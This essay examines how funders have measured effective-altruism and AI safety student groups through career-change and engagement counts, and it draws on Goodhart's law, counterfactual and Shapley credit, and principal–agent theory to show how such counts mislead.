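A student might hear about AI safety on a podcast, take a student group's course, speak to a careers adviser and then attend a summer bootcamp. 80,000 Hours found that people typically engaged with it in several ways over several years before making a highly rated change. Almost all of the most valuable changes involved some in-person contact, either with its staff or with the wider community. Of the 22 people with a change rated 10 in 2018 who said how they had first found 80,000 Hours, 8 had found it through the EA community, so another group or programme could probably have claimed credit for their changes too.

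If three programmes each claim all 10 of the hypothetical group's career changers, their funders see 30 changes when there were only 10. A funder that gets names from all three can remove the duplicates, but it still has to divide the credit for each career change among the programmes, and counterfactual credit doesn't determine how to divide it.

80,000 Hours explained in a footnote how counterfactual credit can add up to more than the good done. A programme's counterfactual credit is the outcome with everyone present minus the outcome with only that programme missing. In the footnote's example, a woman called Sally makes a career change worth 50 units of good after group A spends 49 hours helping her and group B spends one. She would not have changed career without both groups, so each gets 50 − 0 = 50 units of credit, for a total of 100.

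If help from either group alone would have been enough, removing just one of them changes nothing, so each gets 50 − 50 = 0. Neither group gets credit, even though the change would not have happened without at least one of them.

If three programmes were each necessary for the same 10 people to change careers, each can honestly claim 10 changes. A total of 30 claimed changes therefore does not prove that anyone exaggerated.

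In 2018, the philosopher William MacAskill and 80,000 Hours separately encouraged Habiba Islam, then a consultant, to apply for an administrative job at two Oxford research institutes. If either message alone would have persuaded her to apply, neither sender gets counterfactual credit for her application. 80,000 Hours made the broader claim that, without its work since 2011, she would probably not have become involved in effective altruism or considered such a job.

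Funders can lose money by ignoring the overlap. Suppose groups A and B each cost 30 units, on the same scale as Sally's 50. If two funders assess them separately, each pays 30 for something apparently worth 50, but together they pay 60 for the same 50. If either group alone would have been enough, both funders might cut their grants because each group's credit was zero, and the 50 units would be lost.

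The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, removes the double counting. The evaluator imagines the groups arriving in every possible order and averages what each group adds when it arrives. If both groups are necessary, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 50. If either would be enough, the first adds 50 and the second adds nothing. Each group averages 25 in both cases, so the shares add up to the correct total of 50.

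But the Shapley value can mislead a funder who is making only one decision. If group A will carry on regardless, paying 30 for group B gains the full 50, yet B's share of 25 makes the grant look like a waste. Calculating the value also requires guessing what would happen with every possible combination of programmes, and ten programmes have 1,024 combinations. 80,000 Hours wrote that it had considered other methods of sharing credit and found major complications or drawbacks in each, so it kept trying to estimate its counterfactual impact.

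Surveys that report shares of credit, as Open Philanthropy's did for student groups, avoid totals above 100%. However, the shares reflect what people feel influenced them, and someone may feel grateful to a programme that didn't change where they ended up. A funder that pays for all three programmes can instead compare their combined cost with the 10 careers. This would show whether the whole set was worth the money, but not which programme to cut.

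### Five career changes against two

Suppose the funder has solved all of this, and finds that one group produced 5 career changes last year while another of the same size produced 2. Even if both groups had the same underlying rate, chance alone would split 7 career changes at least this unevenly about 45% of the time. Each change would be equally likely to occur at either group, like a toss of a fair coin, and 58 of the 128 possible sequences of 7 tosses give a split of 5–2 or more uneven.

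With only 7 changes, even a 6–1 split would come up by chance in one comparison out of eight. The funder would have to see all 7 at one group before the result passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. More data helps, but slowly:

| Changes at the two groups | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the rates are equal |
|---|---|
| 5 and 2 | 45% |
| 10 and 4 | 18% |
| 15 and 6 | 8% |
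| 20 and 8 | 4% |

At 5 and 2 changes a year, the funder would need four years of records to reach the last row. The calculation also treats every change as independent. If friends follow each other into the same field, as students often do, a gap of this size is even more likely to arise by chance.

80,000 Hours had the same difficulty with much larger numbers. The number of new career changes it rated 10 fell from 50 in 2017 to 38 in 2018. Staff suggested that they might have applied a stricter standard, spent less time advising or become less effective at it, and warned that the data were very noisy. By the same coin-toss calculation, a gap at least that wide would appear about a quarter of the time even if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

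Weighting the changes by impact makes the noise worse, because a few people then dominate the total. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 what donors might pay for each plan change it had recorded, and one person accounted for 36% of the total value. Its best guess for that person was $20 million, with a plausible range from $700,000 to $60 million. A student group's score could likewise depend almost entirely on the estimate for one former member, which could be just as uncertain.

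### The wait between a course and a career

80,000 Hours found that people took about a year after joining its newsletter to report any change of plan, and another two years on average to reach a change rated 100. They needed time to be convinced, and then it often took another 6 to 24 months for them to follow through and for staff to hear about it.

The delay makes recent work look worse than older work. 80,000 Hours divided its points by the hours its advisers had spent, and got 1.0 points an hour for people advised between 2014 and 2016, 0.7 for the second half of 2017 and 0.3 for 2018. Staff thought the main reason for the decline was that the later groups had had less time to change careers. When they compared people advised since summer 2017 at the same length of time after their advice, they saw no trend. A funder comparing a two-year-old student group with a six-year-old one would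 need to make the same correction, with data on far fewer people.

The delay also means that the wrong organizers get credit. 80,000 Hours counted career changes in the year it found out about them, so the ten changes rated 100 in 2018 came mainly from earlier years' work. A student group's committee may turn over every year, so a good set of career changes may be the result of work by organizers who have already left.

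Funders who can't wait could use early changes of plan as a forecast. These have some predictive value, since 69% of the changes 80,000 Hours rated 10 in 2017 had earlier been rated 1. But that is only about 35 people, and 80,000 Hours had rated 866 changes at 1 by the end of 2016, so roughly 4% moved up to 10 during the year. At that rate, if a student group's eight keenest members had all changed their plans, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that none of them would move up within three years.

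## What funders asked groups to report and how they used it

Funders have used counts to learn how a programme was going, to help decide whether to renew a grant, and to set goals for groups. Counts were most closely tied to funding in a grant programme that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) started in 2018. Open Philanthropy, which took over paying student organizers in 2022, seems to have relied far more on its opinion of the organizers.

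| Programme | Figures | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Community Building Grants (CEA), 2018–19 | Members who got an interview in a priority area; later, members working in one | Renewal |
| Campus Specialist programme (CEA), 2021–22 | People becoming highly engaged each year | Goal |
| Group accelerator (CEA), fall 2022 | Highly engaged members, course completions, events | Learning |
| University Group Organizer Fellowship (Open Philanthropy), 2022–25 | Members currently active in the group | Unclear |
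| Pilot university programme (CEA), since 2024 | New highly engaged people, course completions, conference attendance | Goal |
| Pathfinder (Kairos), since 2025 | Kairos's own count of past participants in AI safety jobs | Learning |

An organizer whose salary is up for renewal may feel more pressure from a figure the funder will look at when making that decision than from a published goal with no money attached.

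### Renewals that depended on careers

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) launched Community Building Grants in March 2018, mainly to let people work part-time or full-time on local groups, including student groups. By that October, it had made 22 offers worth $623,000, 18 of which would pay individuals to work on their groups (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2018). Most grantees therefore needed renewal to keep their paid role.

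The first grants couldn't depend on results, so CEA scored applicants on their general ability, their understanding of effective altruism and their group's potential, weighted equally. After a year, the "primary metric" would be the number of members who had applied for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas and reached at least the interview stage. In later years it would be the number who went on to work in those areas. CEA set no minimum for these counts, but funding still depended on them, because it planned to renew the grants it judged successful and perhaps to fund the best groups for longer than a year.

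Counting interviews was sensible because careers take a long time to develop. Many students can apply for an internship within a year of joining a group, and an interview means that someone outside the group thought the application was worth considering. But the number of interviews doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the group.

CEA said it wanted a metric so that groups would know what it viewed favourably and other funders could judge each grant. It also needed evidence to decide which grants to renew and whether to expand the programme. It chose careers because it thought they accounted for much of the grants' value and were outcomes it understood reasonably well. Published criteria also give applicants some protection from a grantmaker's personal impressions, though CEA did not give that as a reason.

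CEA warned that organizers might push members to apply for priority jobs that didn't suit them, use large-scale outreach that did harm, or stop questioning the metric even when they had evidence against it. They might also neglect useful work that didn't count, such as helping other groups. To limit these problems, CEA invited grantees to submit any other outcomes for case-by-case credit and made further funding conditional on representing the community well.

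By the time of the first grant renewals, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was considering individual members' stories as well as counting members. In a comment on CEA's 2019 update, *EA Community Building Grants*, a staff member explained that one of the main considerations was whether particular members had large opportunities to do good that owed a lot to the group. Staff also considered the group's projects, its health and welcomingness, and the scale of its activities. They compared each group's reported outcomes with CEA's criteria, not with other groups' results.

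By then, the programme had raised slightly less than CEA expected, and CEA thought the impact of its grants varied a great deal. It raised the bar for new applicants and expected to offer them only $50,000 to $100,000 in total for the rest of 2019. That made it more important to tell strong groups from weak ones. However, CEA listed the groups that had accepted renewed funding but not any it had turned down, so the list doesn't show whether any group lost its grant because of a low career count.

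In August 2020 CEA stopped taking new applications for Community Building Grants, partly to improve its assessment process and how it measured impact, though existing grantees could still apply for renewal. University groups left the program the following year, but it continued for city and national groups. Naomi N (2026) announced in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* that EA Funds, a grantmaker now part of CEA, would take over evaluating those grants.

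### Eight people a year

In autumn 2021 CEA replaced its grants to university groups with jobs. Campus Specialists would work for CEA for at least two years, each at a university from a short list of top ones, with starting salaries of $66,900 to $80,000 in the US for people with no work experience. In the launch announcement, CEA apologized for problems with the old grants, which had lasted only a year at a time and had left some grantees feeling they could lose both their financial stability and a meaningful career if they failed to meet "certain opaque standards".

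Grantees found the standards opaque, which is a little surprising because CEA had published its main metric three years earlier. The case-by-case judgments may have been the reason. They make it harder to win a renewal by maximizing one metric, but they also leave organizers less certain whether they will have a job next year.

CEA hoped that the new programme would help at least eight people a year on each campus begin a career focused on the world's most important problems. But when a manager on the programme answered questions under the announcement, they gave the benchmark as eight people a year becoming "highly-engaged EAs". The manager defined these as people who had a good understanding of EA principles, reasoned well and had taken significant actions based on those principles, such as making career plans. A second-year student with a new career plan could therefore count towards this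 benchmark years before starting the career.

Eight was an ambitious figure for most groups. CEA thought top campuses were already producing around 8 to 10 such people a year, including those who would have got there anyway. It calculated that ten such people would be worth around $80 million at the start if each created an extra $2 million of value a year for 40 years, discounted at 20% a year. CEA noted that the true figure would be lower because of counterfactuals. If their value was anywhere near that estimate, it made sense for the manager to call the number of highly engaged people per full-time staff member the team's "guiding star".

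CEA justified the focus on top universities with an Open Philanthropy survey of 217 people it thought likely to have careers especially valuable for the long-term future. On average, respondents first came across EA or related ideas at college age. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40–55% of the impact that respondents credited to groups of any kind. The survey is good evidence that a few groups mattered a lot to people Open Philanthropy already rated highly, but much weaker evidence about groups whose members went into global health or animal welfare, because the sample was chosen with the long-term future in mind.

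Specialists would share data from their campuses so that CEA could spot what worked and pass it on. CEA promised them two years of job security, but added in a footnote that it would pay six months' salary if it had to end an underperforming specialist's job early. It did not define underperformance, so it is unclear whether a specialist could have lost their job for missing the benchmark.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) closed the programme in 2022. In *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming*, it explained that the groups team had spread itself too thin and that organizers got more out of other organizations' help. In a survey, full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated CEA's services 4.2 out of 7 on average, against 5.1 for everyone else's. The head of the team also regretted building services that took so long to test. Metrics for groups, for example,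 took a lot of time to communicate about, and it was at least a semester before anyone could see whether they were helpful. These published reasons have little to do with how many people became highly engaged.

### Figures that CEA collected but distrusted

CEA kept its accelerator for new university groups, which offered organizers mentoring, training and usually a stipend. In fall 2022, 63 groups completed it. CEA asked their organizers how many members met its definition of a highly engaged EA, and 27 groups answered. They reported 104 to 119 highly engaged EAs, of whom 55 to 66 had become highly engaged that semester.

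Joris, McCurdy and McKinnon (2023) thought organizers tended to overestimate. Their own "very, very rough guess" in *Retrospective* was that 15 to 25 people had become highly engaged because the groups existed, about a third of the new cases the organizers had reported. The accelerator's contribution was probably smaller still, because many of the groups might have managed without it. Of 20 organizers who described what their semester would have been like without the accelerator, 10 expected it would have been the same or very similar.

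The three were also "quite skeptical of HEA as a good metric" because it didn't specify which actions mattered, organizers interpreted it in very different ways, and it didn't show what a group was like to be in. They used it because they had nothing better. They were still happy with the number of people it suggested for the staff time they had spent, which was a reason to keep running the accelerator.

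CEA also collected totals across the accelerator's groups. Almost 700 people had completed an introductory fellowship in 2022, 250 had been to an EA conference, and organizers had put on over 800 events in six months. Joris and colleagues called these figures interesting but "not the main things" they used to evaluate the programme or individual groups, and were wary of pushing for quantity.

All of this is consistent with collecting the count to learn from it. CEA published totals for the whole cohort, did not rank the groups, and gave no sign that the 104 stipends depended on the answers. Organizers might still have wondered whether their answers affected their stipends, since the people reading the survey ran the programme that paid them.

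### Open Philanthropy backed people

When Open Philanthropy began funding organizers in 2022, it chose them mainly for their personal qualities. Bergal and Zabel listed the most important as being truth-seeking and open-minded, understanding the group's subject (or knowing the limits of one's understanding), having enough social skill not to put people off, and caring about the group. Ambition was only a bonus, and Bergal worried more about ambitious organizers with a weak grasp of the subject than about unambitious ones, because the ambitious ones could misrepresent important ideas to more people.

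She also thought groups would generally do better with a small core of members and plenty of good discussion than by focusing mostly on attracting more people. A high membership figure therefore did not clearly count in an applicant's favour.

Open Philanthropy's stipends for organizers depended more on hours than on results. It based each stipend partly on the organizer's average weekly hours, typically at $21–27 an hour for undergraduates in the US, and generally paid it as a lump sum. Applicants described their planned role and any relevant experience. Those who passed the first screen might then have to answer further questions in writing or on video, or come to an interview. Experience was generally not the main factor, so a first-time organizer with no results to report could still get funded.

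Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) did ask for one count, the number of "engaged members" in a group, on an application form it used after it had stopped paying undergraduates. Engaged members were people currently taking part in a reading group, fellowship or project, or anyone who "engages with the club at least once every two weeks". That is a far lower bar than "highly engaged". In the hypothetical group, all 60 students would have counted as engaged while they were taking the course, compared with the 8 whom the organizers later classed as highly engaged.

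Open Philanthropy also asked applicants about previous funding and invited references from people who could describe the group's activities and impact. By default, it shared applications with its own staff and a few outside advisers. The form doesn't show how much the membership figure mattered. Staff might have used it to judge whether a food budget was reasonable, or counted it against a group whose numbers had fallen since its last grant. Applicants were unlikely to gain much by polishing the answer, since Open Philanthropy advised them to spend less than an hour on the form and thought extra time would rarely change the result.

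Open Philanthropy did consider numbers of members when thinking about organizers' pay. Leaving aside the other risks she discussed, Zabel was fairly confident that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be cost-effective if it made the group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of median. Her argument relies on very strong groups having many more strong members, but it is about organizers' pay in general and doesn't require a count from any one organizer.

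Judging people this way takes time and close contact. Rose wrote that one reason for handing EA groups back to CEA was that CEA knew more than Open Philanthropy about what was happening on campus. Rose also wrote that older data and more recent evaluation work suggested that student groups move graduates into jobs with altruistic impact, but gave no figures.

### CEA's goals since 2024

In October 2024 the benchmark of eight came back. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Updates on CEA’s Pilot University Program* described extra mentoring and retreats for groups at ten universities, including Harvard, Oxford and MIT. By the 2026–27 academic year, CEA wanted each group to have consistently:

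- at least 8 new highly engaged people a year taking significant actions motivated by EA principles
- at least 50 students completing introductory fellowships
- 15 to 20 members attending EA conferences
- a documented process for handing over to new leaders

The count of highly engaged members was at the top of the list, less than two years after CEA staff had been looking for alternatives to it. CEA added in a footnote that the list covered only some of the things it cared about, that it might change its main metrics, and that it didn't want organizers to "naively optimize for these goals".

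Fifty completions would be more than three times the median of 15.5 in CEA's 2022 census. Almost all the pilot groups had at least 20 people signed up for that fall's course. A group that got 20 sign-ups in each of two terms, two-thirds of whom finished, would have about 27 completions in a year. To reach 50 at that completion rate, its organizers would have to recruit nearly twice as many students.

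CEA did not set out any penalty for missing the goals. However, it now both sets the pilot groups' goals and offers EA groups grants for expenses such as pizza. It is unclear whether a pilot group's numbers affect its grants.

The pilot groups had 84 highly engaged members in 2025, an average of 8.4 per group if there were still ten groups. That figure may overstate their early success, because the goal counts only new people each year and some of the 84 may already have been highly engaged. The average could also hide large differences between groups, such as one with 20 and several with 3 or 4.

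The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) now also has growth goals. In February 2026 it reported that 25% more people had engaged with its programmes in 2025 while its spending rose by 0.4%, and that it planned to grow faster in 2026. Student groups' figures count towards those totals, so CEA's staff have a reason to want the groups' figures to rise even if no group's grant depends on them.

### What AI safety groups report now

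Kairos, which now funds AI safety groups, said it would use "slightly different criteria" from Open Philanthropy's to choose organizers. Its Pathfinder Fellowship is open to organizers who help lead a group or plan to found one, have a strong interest in AI safety, and know enough to explain the main risks to a beginner.

Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* asked each organizer to apply individually, with written answers and two short recordings. Applications closed on July 28, and Kairos planned to announce its decisions by August 3, mostly without a follow-up call. This schedule left little time to check what a group's former members were doing.

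Experienced organizers who only need money can apply for a support grant instead. On its spring 2026 form, *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, Kairos asked for the group's goals, planned activities and budget, and for the organizer's weekly hours. It did not ask how many members the group had, how many students had finished a course or how many had changed careers. Applicants could include a number of their own choosing in their goals.

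Kairos also asked these applicants for permission to share their data with organizations that were recruiting, or that were studying funding and support for groups. It promised not to use their answers in judging applications. During the semester, Kairos can also hear about groups from the fellows' mentors, who, according to its *Pathfinder Fellowship*, join a call with Kairos staff about once a month. It is unclear whether a group's numbers come up on those calls or affect its next grant.

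Kairos counts careers itself. In 2026 it used an AI agent to search for people who had been through its programmes and now had full-time AI safety jobs. Staff then checked each case by hand and kept only those at organizations they considered aligned with Kairos's mission, which left about 80. They concluded that a large fraction of these careers were mainly due to Kairos, based on surveys before and after the programmes and the fact that many of the 80 had had no contact with any other AI safety programme.

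This way, student organizers don't have to report their own successes and aren't tempted to exaggerate them. Kairos still has an interest in a high number, because it published the figure in the same announcement as its $50 million from Coefficient Giving. The announcement doesn't show that the money depended on the figure, however. The 80 also include people from Kairos's research programme and its other projects, so the figure can't be used to compare one student group with another.

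Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a database of programme participants and job applicants that several organizations would share. Kairos mainly intends it to help employers find people, but also hopes to use it to track the impact of programmes across the field. With enough records, a funder could use it to look up where a student group's former members had gone, instead of asking the organizers.

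## How a count stops tracking the goal once it becomes a target

When CEA asks a pilot group for eight new highly engaged people a year, it assumes that this count is linked to careers that do good. That link may fail in groups that are trying to reach eight, even if it held in groups whose organizers never thought about the number. Economists and social scientists described this problem in the 1970s, and later writers worked out several ways it can arise. Their arguments show what could happen to a student group under a target, but finding out whether it has happened requires evidence about real organizers.

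### Goodhart, Campbell and the popular version

In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these links between money and income had broken down, often most severely for the measure a country had picked as its target.

In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, the Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as the first to mention what became Goodhart's law. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. He conceded that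 the oil shock and the jump in inflation would have disturbed the relationships anyway, but he was struck that the chosen targets did worst.

The psychologist Donald Campbell had made a similar point in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney conference. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, an employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, so the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. Campbell took such evidence seriously but described it as mostly anecdotal.

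In a student group, either of the two problems described by Campbell's law can occur without the other. Organizers who count two borderline students as highly engaged corrupt the number without changing what the group does. Organizers who drop a good discussion evening because it never produces a highly engaged member make the group worse, even if their count is accurate.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article about the auditing of British universities. Her example was that the more universities expect every student to get an upper second in their exams, the less that result distinguishes one student from another. She was following Keith Hoskin, who had discussed Goodhart's law in 1996. Hood and Piotrowska give the same attribution in *Goodhart's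 Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*.

Strathern's sentence is easier to remember than the originals but sounds more certain. Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend to" collapse. Strathern's sentence is also only about the measure, and a target can ruin a measure while still leaving students better off.

### Picking the group with the highest count

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. In each, a regulator (here, the funder) cannot observe the goal directly and acts on a proxy instead.

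The simplest form is regressional Goodhart, which doesn't require anybody to change their behaviour. A reported count partly reflects a group's true strength and partly reflects noise, such as one committee classifying its members more generously than another. A funder who picks the groups with the highest counts therefore selects for favourable noise as well as strength.

Suppose groups average 6 engaged members, one group reports 12, and half the variation in reports is noise. On average, only half of that group's lead is real, so the best estimate of its true count is 6 + ½ × (12 − 6) = 9. The reported count can be too high even if the organizers didn't exaggerate. This calculation assumes that true strength and noise are independent and that both roughly follow a bell curve.

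The gap between the winning group's reported and actual membership widens as the funder compares more groups. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, includes a formula for the highest score among many candidates. Under this formula, the winner's lead over the average grows with the number of candidates, and a fixed share of that lead is noise. If the reports in the example had a standard deviation of 3, the best of 10 groups would report about 10.6 members on average but actually have 8.3. The best of 100 would report 13.5 and have 9.8. The funder who looked at 100 groups would be more disappointed but would still have found a better group.

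*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct, because the funder can use Bayes' theorem. If every count is equally noisy, the correction leaves the ranking of groups unchanged. But suppose another group has a count of 11 from careful outside interviews, where noise makes up only a fifth of the variation. Its best estimate is 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 10, so it should rank above the group that reported 12, whose corrected estimate is 9.

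### Pushing a count beyond its usual range

The second mechanism, extremal Goodhart, can occur when a target pushes a count outside the range in which anyone has observed its link to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. A researcher who knows how gauge readings relate to damage in ordinary winds would misjudge the damage from a hurricane.

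Among small student groups, those with a larger number of engaged members may lead more students into relevant careers, because members have more people to talk to. A funder who extends that trend to a group of 50 may expect too much, since by then the organizers may have run out of students who care about the ideas and be adding people who mainly come to socialize. The relationship could also weaken gradually. If a first coffee meeting changes a student's plans more often than a fifth one does, a funder who has only seen groups hold one or two per student will overestimate the effect of five.

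*Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because the change can be sudden and there is no sign of it in the earlier data. CEA's pilot groups aim for 50 course completions a year, far above the usual range, so CEA can't learn much from a typical group about how well a course of that size works.

### Changing the thing that the count depended on

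In causal Goodhart, the funder's intervention weakens the correlation between the measure and the goal. Suppose energetic organizers are more likely both to run an introductory course and to help members into good careers. A funder comparing groups would find that those with courses do better. If the funder then makes a course a condition of support, as CEA did for new university groups in its accelerator, every supported group will have one, and having a course will no longer show that the organizers are energetic.

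The students may well benefit from the extra courses. But if organizers' energy produced both the courses and the careers in the other groups, adding a course can't bring a lethargic group up to their level. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even to a regulator who understands the causes perfectly. It would not happen to a funder who only chose among groups that had started courses on their own.

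Funders can make a similar mistake with conferences. If it is mainly keen students who go, attendance is a good sign of keenness. Once the funder pays for everyone's ticket and hotel, attendance rises but becomes a much weaker sign. Whether more students go on to careers in the field depends on how the conference affects those who would otherwise have stayed at home.

### When organizers respond to the count

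The fourth mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, involves someone whose aims differ from the funder's. The best-known version, the cobra effect, is named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which British officials offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

"Adversarial" is a strong word for a student organizer who wants to keep a stipend and sincerely believes the group deserves it. She can raise the count by milder means than the cobra breeders used. She could give a keen attendee a committee post, so that his volunteering hours qualify him as highly engaged. She could also spend her time on students who would have become highly engaged anyway, as the staff in Campbell's employment office chose the easiest cases.

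Hood and Piotrowska found this milder kind of gaming in UK public spending between the early 1990s and the mid-2010s. They used official documents and over 100 interviews to show how officials moved spending into more favourable categories without inventing any of it. They argue that categories written in ordinary language leave room for this. The category "highly engaged" is at least as open to this kind of reclassification as "capital expenditure".

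Such reclassification also spoils comparisons over time. If a group reports 8 highly engaged members before a target is set and 12 after, nobody can tell from the totals alone how much of the difference is real and how much comes from organizers classifying people differently. The same problem can arise when the target has been there from the start, because the pressure to meet it can change, for example when money gets tighter.

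People who set a target may not look hard for problems. Goodhart observed in *Goodhart's law* that authorities often want to show that their targets have been met, and may hold back from acting when they notice manipulation. CEA's growth goals could give its staff the same incentive. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) discusses several remedies, including secrecy and randomization.

Counts can distort groups even when no one games them. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, built a simulation that combined individual choices with a process in which practices spread when the people who use them score well. In a student-group version, groups with high counts would keep their funding, their organizers would mentor newcomers, and new groups would copy their habits. Habits that raise the count would spread whether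 or not they helped students, and organizers could adopt them in the sincere belief that they were following good advice.

In Braganza's model, people's desire to serve the shared goal restrained this process, although competition limited how far they could act on that desire. Many student organizers presumably have the same desire, since they run groups about doing good, but the model can't show whether it is strong enough to restrain the process in their case.

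### Moving hours to the students who count

Suppose a funder tells the hypothetical group that its next grant depends on how many highly engaged members it reports. The organizers have 20 hours a week between them. So far they have spent 12 on preparing and leading discussions and 8 on personal follow-up (coffee meetings and messages to individual students). They now spend 8 hours on discussions and 12 on follow-up.

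The extra conversations lead more students to meet the threshold, and the count rises from 8 to 12. Two years later, only 4 are still involved, the same number as before. Retention has fallen from 50% to 33%, and the group has done no better at its goal.

These numbers come from a simple model in which each weekly hour of follow-up yields one highly engaged member, and the number still involved after two years is the follow-up hours times the discussion hours, divided by 24. The hours are multiplied, so neither activity alone keeps many students involved. This may be because follow-up draws students in and good discussion gives them a reason to stay.

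| Follow-up hours | Discussion hours | Highly engaged | Still involved after two years | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 8 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.2 | 42% |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | 4.0 | 33% |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 2.7 | 17% |

The count rises all the way down the table. The number of people who stay rises very slightly at first, because the group was doing a little less follow-up than it should, then falls to a third below its starting level at 16 hours of follow-up. A funder who sees only the count would think every step was an improvement. The retention rate is not a reliable warning either, since it drops in the second row even though slightly more people stay.

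The table also leaves out some losses. A well-informed critic who came for the arguments would never have been counted, so nobody would notice if she stopped coming when the discussions got worse.

The formula is invented, and real groups may not face this trade-off, but the reasoning behind it is standard economics. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who can measure some of an employee's work better than the rest. If tasks compete for the employee's time, a bonus for the measured task gets the employer more of that task but draws effort away from the task that nobody can measure, and a bigger bonus draws away more.

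The employer may therefore do best by paying a fixed wage, even with a good, objective measure and an employee who responds strongly to incentives. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* illustrates this with schools, which might pay a teacher a salary instead of a bonus based only on test results. Alternatively, a school could split the job, paying a bonus to one teacher who concentrates on maths scores and a salary to another. A student group could also give one organizer a target for follow-up and pay another a flat stipend to lead discussions. Open Philanthropy's stipends were closer to the fixed wage, since they depended partly on hours and not on the number of engaged members.

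The argument assumes that the tasks compete for organizers' effort. If coffee meetings show organizers what students want to talk about, rewarding follow-up might also improve the discussions. The argument also depends on people doing some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, because someone who does only what pays will do very little for a fixed wage. That is probably true of most student organizers, who could find easier ways to earn money.

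### Weak and strong forms of the law

None of this shows how much harm a funder could do by relying heavily on a count. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied that question mathematically in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They wrote the measure M as G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the gap between the two, and worked out what happens as someone selects more and more strictly on M.

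They distinguished two forms of the law. In the weak form, stricter selection eventually becomes useless, because scores no longer indicate which of the top candidates are better. In the strong form, it becomes harmful, because a higher score among the top candidates indicates a worse candidate.

Which form applies depends largely on how often the gap is extremely large, or how heavy its tail is. Adult height has a thin tail, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average, while wealth has a heavy tail, and some people have many thousands of times the average.

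If the gap between reports and true strength follows a bell curve, which has thin tails, the damage is slight. In the example where half the variation in reports is noise, the correlation between the two is 0.71 across all groups, but falls to about 0.38 within the top tenth and 0.30 within the top hundredth. Differences near the top are therefore less useful to the funder, though groups with higher reports are still stronger on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign because the goal keeps rising even as the correlation weakens.

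A heavy-tailed gap is more dangerous. Suppose 100 groups have true counts spread evenly from 2 to 10. All report accurately except two average groups with 6 members each, which misread the form and report 40. (One group in CEA's 2022 census misread a question about events in much the same way.) If a funder backs the top 20 groups by reported count, their true counts average about 9. The average drops to about 8.4 for the top 5 and to 6 for the top 2, which is no better than picking at random.

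El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved a general version of this for a goal with an upper limit and a gap between measure and goal that follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal rises, then falls back to the average. They also estimated how closely a measure must correlate with the goal for strict selection to be safe in such cases. With a correlation of 0.9, it is unsafe to select a smaller group than the top 49%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which an organizer's headcount is unlikely to reach.

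The result reverses if the goal has a heavier tail than the gap. An extremely high score then almost always reflects a high value of the goal, and the correlation between the two among the top candidates approaches 1. In CEA's 2022 census, the median student group reported 6 engaged members but the mean was nearly 12, so a few groups must have reported far more than the rest. CEA judged most of those large figures genuine, which is weak evidence that high counts identify groups with many engaged members.

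A headcount can mislead a funder who cares about impact. It gives everyone a weight of 1, so a member who does enormous good or harm barely affects it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, more speculatively, that when the goal has a long tail and the measure does not, the tail of the gap between them mirrors the goal's. If a few groups do far more good or harm than their counts indicate, a funder who selects on the count may miss the good ones and back the harmful ones.

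The worst cases arise when the gap depends on the goal. Weak groups might exaggerate most because they are most afraid of losing their grants. If the two groups that reported 40 had true counts of 2, the funder's top two would be the worst of the hundred. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that, with some kinds of dependence, stricter selection can make the expected outcome worse without limit.

However, lighter tails can sometimes be worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed a case in which large gaps between the measure and the goal tended to occur where the goal's value was low. Selecting on the measure drove the goal towards its minimum, and the decline was faster when the gap had a lighter tail. They called for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice. For student groups, that would mean comparing many groups' counts with what their members went on to do.

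### When a target does no harm

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, cautions that these mechanisms don't make every proxy harmful and that optimizing harder doesn't always lower performance. The effects depend on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

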